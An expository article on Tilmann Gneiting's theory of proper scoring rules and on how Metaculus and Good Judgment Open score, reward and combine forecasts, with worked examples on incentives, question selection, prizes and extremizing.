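# Tilmann Gneiting's Scoring Rule Theory and AI Forecasting Platforms

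## What makes a scoring rule proper?

A scoring rule assigns a number to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. If someone forecasts a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, the rule calculates a score from the 70% and whether it rains. A forecaster's average score over many forecasts measures how good the forecaster is. Meteorologists developed the first scoring rules to check weather forecasts. Forecasting websites now use them to rank people and AI systems on questions about politics, science and technology.

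Much of the modern theory comes from Tilmann Gneiting, a statistician at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) and the Heidelberg Institute for Theoretical Studies. He won the American Mathematical Society's 2024 Ulf Grenander Prize for work that includes weather forecasting, according to KIT's *The Foundations of the Science of Forecasting* (2023). The standard reference on scoring rules is *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation* (2007), which he and Adrian Raftery wrote at the University of Washington. An earlier version is available as a November 2005 technical report.

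A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, where the expected score is calculated using that same probability. It is strictly proper if no other report does as well.

### A belief of 80%

The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and reports r. They expect to pay (1 − r)² with probability 0.8 and r² with probability 0.2, which comes to

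0.8(1 − r)² + 0.2r² = (r − 0.8)² + 0.16.

The squared term is zero only at r = 0.8, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.8 gets the best expected score by reporting 0.8. The remaining 0.16 reflects the uncertainty of the event and is the same for every report.

A rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened rewards exaggeration, even though it looks as fair as the Brier score. If a forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and reports a probability r, the expected score is 0.8r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.2 + 0.6r, which rises until r = 1. An honest report scores 0.68 on average, while a false claim of certainty scores 0.80. Gneiting and Raftery show the same defect for numerical quantities. A forecaster whose true belief is a standard bell curve expects a score of about 0.28 from reporting it, and close to 0.40 from reporting a very narrow spike at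 its centre.

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau set out to prevent this kind of gaming. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he complained that forecasters under existing scoring schemes were "hedging" or "playing the system", since it was often easier to analyse the score than the weather. His original formula adds the squared gaps over all the categories, so for a yes-or-no event the score runs from 0 to 2 and is double that of the version above. Ten sample rain forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who knew in advance only that it would rain on three of the ten occasions, and said 30% every time, would have scored 0.42.

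Propriety matters even when nobody is tempted to misreport a forecast. For example, an improper rule can rank a computer model's distorted forecast above the correct one. *Scoring probabilistic forecasts* (2007) argues that only proper scores evaluate probability forecasts consistently, whether or not the scores influence anyone's behaviour.

### Convex functions and tangent lines

Gneiting and Raftery characterise all the proper rules at once. Every regular proper rule comes from a convex function, meaning a curve that never bends downwards, and every such function gives a proper rule. Strictly convex functions, which have no straight stretches, give the strictly proper rules. "Regular" means that scores are finite, except that a forecaster who gave zero probability to what happened may receive minus infinity. For a yes-or-no event, with scores treated as rewards, the rule has the form

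S(p,1) = G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) if the event happens,
S(p,0) = G(p) − pG′(p) if it does not,

where p is the reported probability, G is the convex function and G′ is its slope. (At a corner, any line that touches the curve from below will do.)

The formula can be pictured as a graph of G over the interval from 0 to 1, with a tangent at the reported probability r. The tangent's height at 1 is the reward if the event happens, and its height at 0 is the reward if it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is p expects the average of these rewards, weighted by p and 1 − p. This average is the tangent's height at p, or G(r) + (p − r)G′(r). Because G is convex, its graph never falls below its tangents, so the most the forecaster can expect is G(p). Reporting r = p achieves this maximum, and no other report does if the graph has no straight segments.

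Conversely, under any proper rule, an honest forecaster's expected reward is a convex function of their belief. For any fixed report, the expected reward is a straight line when plotted against belief. Honest reporting earns the highest value among these lines at every belief, and the upper edge of a collection of straight lines is always convex.

The Brier score comes from G(p) = p² − p, whose slope is 2p − 1. Substitution gives S(p,1) = −(1 − p)² and S(p,0) = −p², which is the Brier penalty with a minus sign. The log score comes from G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), whose slope is ln p − ln(1 − p). Substitution gives S(p,1) = ln p and S(p,0) = ln(1 − p), so the log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred, and higher is better.

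The table shows the expected score for several reports when the forecaster's true belief is 80%. The last column is for a cruder rule that gives one point if the outcome the forecaster rated more likely happens, and half a point if the forecaster rated both outcomes equally likely.

| Report | Brier (lower is better) | Log (higher is better) | Probability of the outcome (higher is better) | One point for the likelier outcome (higher is better) |
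|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.20 | −0.59 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.16 | −0.50 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.17 | −0.54 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 100% | 0.20 | −∞ | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The one-point rule is proper but not strictly proper. An honest report never has a lower expected score than another report, but all reports above 50% score the same, so the rule does not distinguish 60% from 100%. Its convex function is two straight lines that form a V.

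The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper, but they penalize errors very differently. The expected penalty for reporting r when the true probability is p is the gap at p between the curve of expected scores for honest reports and its tangent at r. For the Brier score this gap is (p − r)², so if the true probability is 80%, reports of 60% and 100% have the same expected penalty. For the log score it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, which becomes infinite when someone reports 100% for an event that might not happen.

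A 1989 result by Mark Schervish, which Gneiting and Raftery restate, explains the difference. Someone might take a precaution whenever the forecast probability exceeds a threshold, which depends on what the precaution costs and what it would save. A proper score adds up the losses from relying on the forecast over all such thresholds, with some weight on each. The Brier score weights them equally. The log score gives a threshold q the weight 1/(q(1 − q)), which is very large near 0 and 1, where the difference between a 1% and a 0.1% risk matters most. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that two proper rules may rank the same imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

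### Dates and quantities

Many questions ask for a number or a date, and there the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the main alternative to the log score. Let F(y) be the forecast probability that the quantity is at most y, and let x be the value that occurs. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy,

where 1{y ≥ x} is 1 when y is at least x and 0 otherwise. At each threshold y the integrand is the Brier score for the question "will the quantity be at most y?", and the integral adds these up. Lower is better in this form.

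Suppose an event occurs in 2030. Forecaster A gave 20% to 2030 and 80% to 2029, while Forecaster B gave 20% to 2030 and 80% to 2026. Both gave the correct year the same probability, so both have a log score of ln 0.2, about −1.61. Under the CRPS, A's cumulative probability was 0.8 for one year when it should have been 0, which gives a penalty of 0.8² × 1 = 0.64. B's was 0.8 for four years, which gives a penalty of 0.8² × 4 = 2.56.

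The log score ignores the difference between A and B because it is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability, or probability density, that the forecast gave to the value that occurred. José Bernardo proved in 1979, under some regularity conditions, that every proper local rule for a continuous quantity has the form a log p(x) + f(x), where a is not negative and f depends only on the outcome. Apart from the scale a and the added term f(x), this is the log score. Bernardo thought a local rule was right for judging a scientist's conclusions, since only the probability close to the truth should count. Gneiting and Raftery considered this debatable and largely sided with the atmospheric scientists, who wanted forecasts to get credit for near misses.

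The case for giving credit for near misses is mostly practical. Somebody who planned around A's forecast would have been ready one year early, compared with four years early for B's. The CRPS also handles forecasts that have no density, such as a rainfall forecast with a positive probability of exactly zero, and for a single-number forecast it reduces to the absolute error. Scoring densities can also cause problems. In a 2005 forecasting challenge where the target values were discrete, the log score encouraged entrants to put artificially high densities on those values.

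Crediting near misses requires a measure of nearness. The CRPS is in the units of the quantity being forecast, so averaging scores across questions can let a question in dollars swamp one in years. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) introduces a scale-invariant version. The log score does not have this problem when comparing forecasters on the same questions, because a change of units shifts every forecaster's score by the same amount.

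### Changing a score without spoiling it

Platforms rarely publish raw scores. They rescale them, compare them with a benchmark or convert them into points, and some of these steps keep the rule proper. Multiplying by a positive constant does, and so does adding any term that depends only on the outcome, as Waghmare and Ziegel note. The same reasoning covers any term that the forecaster cannot affect, such as a rival's score on the same question, because it changes the total but not the best report. Sums of proper scores are also proper.

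Nonlinear transformations of a proper score generally make it improper. The square root of the Brier score on one question is the absolute difference between the forecast r and the outcome. If a forecaster believes the probability is 80%, the expected value of this root is 0.8 − 0.6r, which is lowest at r = 1, so the forecaster again has an incentive to claim certainty. Taking the root after averaging over all the questions doesn't change the forecasters' ranking, but the resulting score is still not exactly proper.

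A skill score expresses a forecaster's score as a fraction of the possible improvement over a reference forecast, so that 1 is perfect and 0 matches the reference. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper, because the denominator depends on the outcome. On a single question where the reference forecast is 10%, the skill score divides the forecaster's Brier penalty by 0.81 if the event happens and by 0.01 if it does not. Errors in the second case weigh so heavily that a forecaster who believes 80% gets the best expected skill score by reporting about 5%. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the benefit of such hedging fades as the number of independent forecasts grows, so a skill score over hundreds of questions is much less vulnerable to it than one over a handful.

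The same work also warns that average scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations, because some things are easier to predict than others. A perfect forecaster of coin flips has an expected Brier score of 0.25, while a mediocre one who says 90% about events with a true probability of 99% has a better expected score of 0.018. The gap comes entirely from the questions, and a forecaster who can choose which ones to answer can exploit it.

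### Calibration and sharpness

Gneiting's other main contribution is an account of what makes a forecast good. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) proposes that forecasters should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, and it doesn't depend on the outcomes.

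Neither calibration nor sharpness is enough alone. A forecaster who always claims certainty is perfectly sharp but often wrong. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

A simulation in the same paper shows that forecasters of different quality can pass a calibration check almost equally well. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer drew a random "state of the atmosphere" and then drew an outcome from a bell curve centred on that state. An ideal forecaster saw the state and reported the correct curve. A "climatological" forecaster ignored it and reported the same wide long-run curve every time. Two others made deliberate errors that roughly cancelled out. Gneiting and colleagues then used a standard test, which records where each outcome falls within the forecast distribution and checks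 whether those positions are spread evenly. The positions were spread almost equally evenly for all four forecasters. A proper score does separate them. The formula for bell curves gives an expected CRPS of about 0.56 for the ideal forecaster and 0.80 for the climatological one.

Proper scores reflect both calibration and sharpness, so a single score can rank forecasters, but it does not show which of the two a poor forecaster lacks. It is less certain that the sharpest calibrated forecast is always the ideal one. Gneiting and colleagues called this a conjecture, deliberately stated it loosely, and showed that the weaker kinds of calibration are not enough for it to hold.

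### Who contributed what

The rules are much older than the 2007 article. Brier published the quadratic score in 1950, though Border, in the lecture notes *Convexity and incentive design*, finds Brier's argument that it encourages honesty hard to follow. I. J. Good proposed the log score in a 1952 paper and proved it strictly proper. John McCarthy, better known for designing the programming language Lisp, stated the convexity theorem for a finite list of outcomes in 1956, without a proof. In a letter about that work, McCarthy (1981) described the problem as paying a weatherman to reveal his actual probabilities. He also recalled that he had already lost interest when a colleague found an error in the case of only two possible weather outcomes.

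In 1971, Leonard Savage made scoring rules part of the foundations of subjective probability, with a general formula that he called "figurative". James Matheson and Robert Winkler extended the rules from discrete to continuous distributions in *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions* (1976), the usual citation for the CRPS.

Gneiting and Raftery proved the convexity theorem for arbitrary probability spaces, with a simpler argument than earlier partial versions, and made Savage's formula rigorous. They also argued for the CRPS as a standard score, extended it to forecasts of several quantities at once, and introduced a score for prediction intervals that accounts for both their width and how often they contain the true value.

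The article is less closely tied to forecasting platforms than its standing might suggest. Waghmare and Ziegel cite Good Judgment Open, which uses the Brier score, and Metaculus, which uses the log score, as applications of proper scoring. This shows that the theory applies to the platforms, but not that their designers took the rules from Gneiting and Raftery. Both scores had been in print since 1952, so a platform could adopt either without knowing the general theorem.

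## How do Metaculus and Good Judgment score forecasters, and does honesty pay?

Metaculus and Good Judgment Open are websites where the public assigns probabilities to answers to questions about world events. Metaculus uses the log score and Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, so a forecaster who cares only about the expected score on one forecast should report what they believe. Honest reporting can stop being the best strategy when a site averages scores over time, ranks people by them or uses them to divide prize money.

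### Metaculus's scores

The log score for a yes-or-no question is never above zero. Users found this unintuitive, according to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, so the site rescales it. Its Baseline score gives 0 to a forecast of 50% and 100 to a perfect forecast. If p is the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that happened, the score is

100 × (1 + log₂ p).

On questions with more than two possible answers, a forecast that spreads its probability evenly among them scores zero. The table gives Metaculus's example of a forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance.

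| Report | Expected score | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | +24 | +48 | −74 |
| 80% | +28 | +68 | −132 |
| 90% | +21 | +85 | −232 |
| 99% | −34 | +99 | −564 |

Metaculus only accepts probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the worst possible Baseline score is −897 instead of minus infinity. For numerical questions, it adds a small uniform component to every forecast distribution and limits how sharp the distribution can be. Baseline scores on those questions run from −230 to +183.

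Questions can stay open for months or years, and Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the whole period. Each forecast stands until the forecaster replaces it, and the score is zero before the first forecast. In one of the site's examples, a user skips the first day of a five-day question, says 40% on the second day and 70% on the third, does nothing on the fourth and says 80% on the fifth. The event happens, so the daily scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, for an average of +27.

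This rewards people for updating often as well as for good judgment. Metaculus concedes that people without time to update may score poorly for that reason alone. A spot score avoids this problem by using only the forecast in place at one specified moment, usually when the site reveals the community's combined forecast. That makes it a natural choice for comparing people with AI bots, which can update every forecast around the clock.

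A forecaster's Peer score is 100 times the difference between their log score and the average log score of everyone else on the question. Suppose three people forecast 80%, 60% and 50%, and the event happens. Their log scores are −0.22, −0.51 and −0.69. The first person's Peer score is +38, and the other two get −5 and −33. Peer scores on a question always sum to zero.

Subtracting the other forecasters' scores keeps the rule proper because a forecaster's own report does not affect those scores. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) attributes this method to a 2004 scoring rule by Kilgour and Gerchak. The argument assumes that forecasters cannot influence their rivals' reports. A forecaster who can mislead rivals can also raise their own Peer score that way.

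### Log or Brier, and credit for near misses

Metaculus chose the log score over the Brier score because it wants good forecasts of rare, consequential events, and the log score is more sensitive to probabilities below 10% or above 90%. Suppose one forecaster says 0.1% when the true probability is 1%, and another says 50% when the true probability is 50.9%. Both are off by 0.9 percentage points, so the expected Brier penalty for the error is the same, but the expected log penalty is nearly 90 times larger for the first forecaster, who understated the risk tenfold.

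For numerical questions, Metaculus considered replacing the log score with a distance-sensitive score such as the CRPS. In a survey, many users found it counterintuitive that the log score gives no credit for near misses. But many also found distance-sensitive scores unintuitive for forecasts with two separate peaks, and such scores are a bit more complicated. Opinion was fairly evenly split, so Metaculus kept the log score. This is a reasonable way to break a tie, but it does not address Gneiting and Raftery's case for giving credit for near misses.

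### Good Judgment Open's scores

Good Judgment grew out of a research team that competed in Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a four-year forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Merkle and Hartman (2018) describe the tournament's scoring in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*. ACE used Brier's original formula, with scores from 0 to 2. It averaged each question's daily scores over the days the question was open, then averaged those averages across questions.

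Good Judgment Open uses the same 0-to-2 scale. A forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. The site carries each forecast forward until the forecaster changes it, and averages the daily scores from the first forecast onwards. It also reports a relative score, which subtracts the crowd's Brier score from the forecaster's, so a negative score means the forecaster did better than the crowd. RAND ranked 3,433 forecasters by relative Brier score on a similar platform, which has since closed.

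When a question's answers have a natural order, such as price bands, the ACE rule calculates a Brier score at each boundary between answers, using the probability the forecaster put below it, and averages these scores. This method is close to the CRPS.

Suppose there are three price bands and the price ends up in the lowest. Forecasters A and B both gave that band 20%, but A put the other 80% on the middle band and B put it on the highest. The ordinary Brier score is 1.28 for both. Under the ordered rule, A is wrong at only one of the two boundaries and scores (0.64 + 0)/2 = 0.32, while B is wrong at both and scores 0.64. Both ordered scores double on the 0-to-2 scale. The ordered rule therefore gives credit for near misses, unlike the Metaculus score for numerical questions.

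### Choosing the easy questions

A proper score gives forecasters a reason to be honest about the questions they answer, but not to answer the right ones. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that a forecaster who wants a low average Brier score should skip hard questions even when they know the exact probability. If their average is 0.09 on the 0-to-1 scale, they should expect it to get worse when they forecast an event whose probability q is between 10% and 90%, because even a perfect forecast has an expected score of q(1 − q). Any forecast between 30% and 70% will make their average worse whatever the outcome.

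Subtracting the crowd's score helps adjust for question difficulty but gives forecasters a different reason to skip questions. If the crowd says 5% and a forecaster knows the event won't happen, the most they can gain is 0.005 on the 0-to-2 scale. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by more than 0.05 on average, so answering would lower their average.

Their proposed remedies are to make everyone answer every question, or to treat a missing answer as agreement with the community. Adding up relative scores instead of averaging them also works, since any question with an expected gain is then worth answering. But adding them up also rewards copying the crowd. The crowd's average forecast has a better Brier score than its members have on average, so someone who knows nothing about a question can gain by repeating that forecast. Those copies make the crowd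 slower to respond to news.

Metaculus has had both problems. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported complaints about its old points system, which on some questions gave points even for a maximally wrong forecast. A person who spent one second on each of a thousand questions could earn more than one who spent an hour on a single question. Metaculus founder Anthony Aguirre replied that the site is more useful when people make more predictions, and that the best strategy for spammers was to repeat the existing forecast, which doesn't harm accuracy.

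Metaculus now has separate leaderboards for the two styles of forecasting, one ranking people by the sum of their Baseline scores and the other by their average Peer score. When it first tried ranking by average Peer score, the winners had been lucky on fewer than five questions. With a minimum of 30 questions, the winners had all answered between 30 and 40. The site now adds scores of zero for anyone with fewer than 40 questions to bring their total to 40.

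This deals with luck, but a forecaster who averages +20 still has a reason to skip a question where they expect +5. Metaculus acknowledges this and has suggested letting users declare before their first forecast whether a question will count. Its tournaments avoid the problem by adding up Peer scores and counting unanswered questions as zero. Metaculus also hides the community forecast at first on many tournament questions to discourage copying.

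### Keeping information back

Rankings also give forecasters a reason not to help each other. If someone posts a useful source, their rivals' scores improve and their own relative score gets worse. Sempere and Lawsen found that nine of Metaculus's top ten forecasters had commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they had answered. One top-ten forecaster said they had started commenting less, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, because sharing was against their interests.

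That is suggestive, but writing comments also takes time, and nobody knows how often the same people would comment without rankings. On Good Judgment Open, forecasters can see each other's probabilities, so a sudden move to 100% by someone with a good record reveals information even without a comment.

Active deception is a more serious possibility. Sempere and Lawsen didn't consider it an urgent problem in 2021, but they cite a 2017 case in which a contract on the betting site PredictIt fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 cents after a dubious Senate poll. They also point out that forecasters could improve their own relative scores by making bad forecasts from fake accounts.

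One remedy is to pay a group according to the accuracy of its joint forecast. Another is to pay individuals partly for their own accuracy and partly for the crowd's. This only works if the score directly sets the payment, because splitting a fixed prize according to score makes the forecasters rivals again. But if the score sets the payment, the organiser can't know the total cost in advance, which funders are unlikely to welcome.

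### Questions that end early

Sempere and Lawsen's most technical objection is that averaging a proper score over time can make it improper. Suppose a question lasts two days, and on each day the event has a 50% chance of happening if it hasn't happened already. At the start, the event's probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%.

A site that averages the Brier score only over the days the question was open treats the first day's forecast, r, differently depending on the outcome. If the event happens on the first day, r determines the whole score. Otherwise the question stays open and r determines half of it. The expected contribution of r is therefore

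0.5(1 − r)² + 0.25(1 − r)² × 0.5 + 0.25r² × 0.5 = 0.625(1 − r)² + 0.125r²,

which is lowest at r = 0.625/0.75, or about 83%. If each day has a fixed weight of one half, the expression becomes 0.375(1 − r)² + 0.125r², and the best report is 75%.

The distortion grows when the event could end a long question very early. In Sempere and Lawsen's main example, an event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks into a one-year question, and otherwise will not happen at all. The best report for the first two weeks is 74%. For a belief of 1% on a two-year question that might end after a day, they give the best report as 99.86%. This appears to be a slip, since their formula gives about 88%, but that is still far above the 1% belief.

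It is harder to tell how much this has affected real forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen show that the crowd on Good Judgment Open initially gave too high a probability that Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021, as the incentive would lead us to expect. They don't think forecasters did this deliberately. This is only one question, and people may simply have overestimated the chance.

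The flaw could also have influenced research on how to combine forecasts. In another example from Sempere and Lawsen, an event has a 25% chance of happening on each of four days. Pushing the honest probabilities away from 50% improves the expected score from 0.193 to 0.182 if the average covers only open days, but worsens it from 0.154 to 0.160 if the weights are fixed. An analyst tuning a method on ACE data might therefore have favoured forecasts that were too extreme. Sempere and Lawsen guess that the effect was small.

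Metaculus keeps the weights constant through what it calls score truncation. If a question resolves early, every forecaster scores zero from then until the scheduled closing date, and those zeros count in the average. Each day therefore has the same weight whenever the question resolves, as if it were a separate question. The disadvantage is that correct forecasts can get very low scores. A forecaster who says 80% on a ten-day question that resolves "yes" after one day gets +68 for that day, but only about +7 overall. Metaculus has an FAQ entry on why a correct forecast can get a small score.

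Good Judgment already knew about the problem when Sempere and Lawsen contacted it. The company told them it had raised the issue with IARPA during ACE, but that the other participants had voted against a correction. It also said that its superforecasters' private platform had a proper scoring rule, unlike the public site at the time.

### Prizes

Even a proper score stops rewarding honesty if forecasters care only about coming first. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance and another who believes it has a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, and so sees a 20% chance of winning. Reporting something above 90% instead would raise that chance to 80%, because the first forecaster would then win whenever the event happens.

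People do act on this incentive. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 competition to predict US college basketball results. He said afterwards that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, and had chosen the submission most likely to win a prize.

Sempere and Lawsen estimated the size of the incentive by simulating a five-question tournament with 30 other players. A forecaster who knew the true distributions and reported them honestly finished in the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting one forecast raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. With about ten or more questions, distorting a single forecast helped much less. The simulated rivals did not respond strategically, so these numbers are only a rough guide. Good Judgment's superforecaster title creates a similar incentive because it goes to people in the top 2%.

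Metaculus tries to reduce the problem by paying many forecasters. Since March 2024, each forecaster's share of a tournament's prize pool has been proportional to the square of their total Peer score, and people with negative totals get nothing. Previously, prizes grew exponentially with the score. Metaculus says squaring encourages people to answer every question and to start early. It describes the method as "essentially proper" if a tournament has enough independent questions.

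The algebra supports this claim, but also shows where it fails. Suppose a forecaster has S points before the last question, and X is their Peer score on that question. If the total stays positive, their expected prize is proportional to

E[(S + X)²] = (S + E[X])² + Var(X).

Honest reporting maximises E[X], but the variance term favours riskier reports. When S is large, a small loss in E[X] far outweighs any gain from added variance, but when S is small, a riskier report can do better than an honest one. The table gives the best report for someone who believes 80% when everyone else says 60%, assuming that the total used to divide the prize pool is fixed.

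| Points before the last question | Number of questions at +20 each | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 99.9%, the site's maximum |
| 500 | 25 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 5,000 | 250 | 80% |

In the first row, claiming near-certainty raises the expected prize by about 11%. So "essentially proper" is a fair description for a strong forecaster in a long tournament, but not for someone with a low total or for anyone in a short tournament. Correlated questions make the description even less accurate, because they behave like fewer independent ones, though Metaculus gives highly correlated questions less weight. Metaculus also no longer pays prizes below $50, which gives people just under that amount another reason to gamble.

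Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed formula can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. There are only finitely many possible winners but infinitely many possible reports, so some dishonest reports must do just as well as the honest one. Their solution is a lottery. For a single event with n forecasters, each forecaster's chance of winning can be

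(1 + own score − average score of the others) / n,

where the score is one minus the squared gap between forecast and outcome. These chances are never negative and add up to 1. Each forecaster's chance is a proper score, so maximising the chance of winning means being honest.

However, the prize depends mostly on luck. In the example with beliefs of 80% and 90%, if the true probability is 80%, the forecaster who is exactly right wins only 50.5% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, no other honest mechanism does better for two forecasters and one event.

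For many events, they suggest running a separate lottery for each and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. The chance of picking the best forecaster approaches 100% as the number of events grows. But the method guarantees honesty only if learning about one event would not change anyone's beliefs about the others, which is a strong assumption for a tournament on a single subject.

Sempere and Lawsen also recommend lotteries for small tournaments, but they warn that forecasters have little reason to work hard if better forecasters are only slightly more likely to win. A lottery also wouldn't stop people from taking risks to build a reputation, since they can enter many competitions and publicise only the ones that went well. Keeping the winners anonymous would help, though the organisers might then have to offer more money.

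## How are forecasts combined and track records compared?

Scores and prizes go to individual forecasters, but most people who consult a forecasting site want one probability for each question, so the site has to combine many forecasts into one. Comparing track records is a separate problem, and it becomes difficult when people and AI systems have answered different questions.

### Why the average is too cautious

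Averaging is one way to combine forecasts, but *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) proves that a weighted average of two or more distinct, calibrated forecasts is always uncalibrated and lacks sharpness.

Suppose an event starts with a 50% chance. Two forecasters each receive a separate clue that points the right way 70% of the time, and both clues suggest the event will happen. Each forecaster correctly says 70%, so their average is also 70%. But each clue multiplies the odds by 7/3, so the two together raise them from 1:1 to 49:9, and the event happens about 84% of the time when the average is 70%.

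Over many such questions, each forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.210. The average of their forecasts scores 0.193 and the correct combination scores 0.181, so averaging achieves only a little over half of the possible improvement.

Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is to average the forecasts and then pass the average through a curve, the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution. Past forecasts determine the curve's two parameters. If both are 3, the curve turns 70% into 84% and 30% into 16%, and leaves 50% unchanged.

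*Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) extends the result to forecasts of quantities, where averaging tends to make the combined distribution too wide. This widening helps explain why plain averaging often works well in practice, since it corrects some of the overconfidence when the individual distributions are too narrow. Combining the forecasters' evidence instead of their probabilities would be ideal, but forecasters often can't say exactly what their evidence is.

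### Extremizing

Moving a combined probability away from 50% to correct for this caution is called extremizing. Researchers in the Good Judgment Project, the team that Good Judgment grew out of, argued for it in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014). The first reason is that probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so random errors near the ends of the scale mostly pull the average towards 50%. The second is that each forecaster allows for their own ignorance but not for what the rest of the group knows. Taking the median avoids the first problem but not the second.

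A common method converts the probability to log odds, multiplies by a factor and converts back. In the example above, a factor of 2 gives exactly the right answer. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested a one-parameter formula of this kind on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. The formula beat several widely used alternatives.

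Metaculus's main community forecast is a median of users' forecasts, weighted by recency because many users do not return to update old ones. The median is not extremized, so two forecasts of 70% produce a community forecast of 70%, however different the evidence behind them.

Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, compared these methods on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

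| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average, all forecasts weighted equally | 0.138 |
| Median, all forecasts weighted equally | 0.134 |
| Average, weighted by recency | 0.122 |
| Median, weighted by recency | 0.121 |
| Average log odds, weighted by recency | 0.116 |
| The same, extremized by a factor of 1.55 | 0.111 |
| The same, extremized away from 36% instead of 50% | 0.106 |

Recency mattered more than extremizing. Sevilla chose the factor of 1.55 because it worked well on these same questions, which risks overfitting, so he also tried a factor that Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden had derived from theory. Their factor approaches 1.73 as the number of forecasters grows, and it also scored 0.111. The last row uses their factor too, but it benefits from hindsight, because 36% is the share of these questions that resolved "yes".

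### When extremizing fails

The right amount of extremizing depends on how much of the forecasters' information overlaps. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2016) describes a basket containing a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters each see a flip come up heads. Each forecasts a 2/3 chance that the coin is two-headed. The best combined forecast is still 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 4/5 if they saw different flips. The individual forecasts are identical in both cases, so no formula that uses only those forecasts can give the right answer in both.

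Extremizing can also move a forecast in the wrong direction. In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017), Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues argue that forecasts should move away from the base rate, not from 50%. Their example is rain in Phoenix, Arizona, which falls on about 10% of days. Suppose two forecasters with independent evidence both say 30%. Each has found a reason to think rain is much more likely than usual, and combining their evidence gives about 62%. Doubling the log odds in the usual way gives about 16%, which is worse than leaving the average at 30%.

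Lichtendahl and colleagues also show that when forecasters share information, the best combination can be less extreme than the average. They note that statistical models often overlap in this way because they pick up similar features from the same training data. Extremizing the forecasts of similar AI models as though they came from independent experts could therefore make the combined forecast badly overconfident.

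### Checking calibration

A reliability diagram is the usual way to check calibration. It groups forecasts into bins, such as 60–70%, and plots how often the events in each bin happened. A calibrated forecaster's points lie close to the diagonal.

The choice of bins can change the result. Suppose a forecaster says 61% on 100 questions, of which 50 resolve "yes", and 69% on another 100, of which 80 resolve "yes". In a single 60–70% bin, the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 65%, so the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated. Splitting the bin at 65% shows that both sets of forecasts were off by 11 percentage points.

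Timo Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Alexander Jordan developed a method in 2021 that removes this choice by using the data to set the bins. It sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and calculates how often the event happened at each value. If the event happened less often at one value than at the next lower one, the method merges the two, and it continues until the frequencies never fall as the forecasts rise.

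The same method splits an average score into three parts, as Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) explain in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*:

score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always forecasting the overall frequency of "yes". Discrimination is how much that score improves when each forecast is replaced with the observed frequency in its bin. Miscalibration is how much worse the original forecasts scored than these replacements. The table applies the formula to the 200 questions above.

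| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 61% or 69% | 0.012 | 0.023 | 0.228 | 0.217 |
| Always says 65% | 0 | 0 | 0.228 | 0.228 |

The second forecaster is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. The first has the better score despite being miscalibrated, and their forecasts would also be easy to improve, because anyone who knew their record could read 61% as 50% and 69% as 80%.

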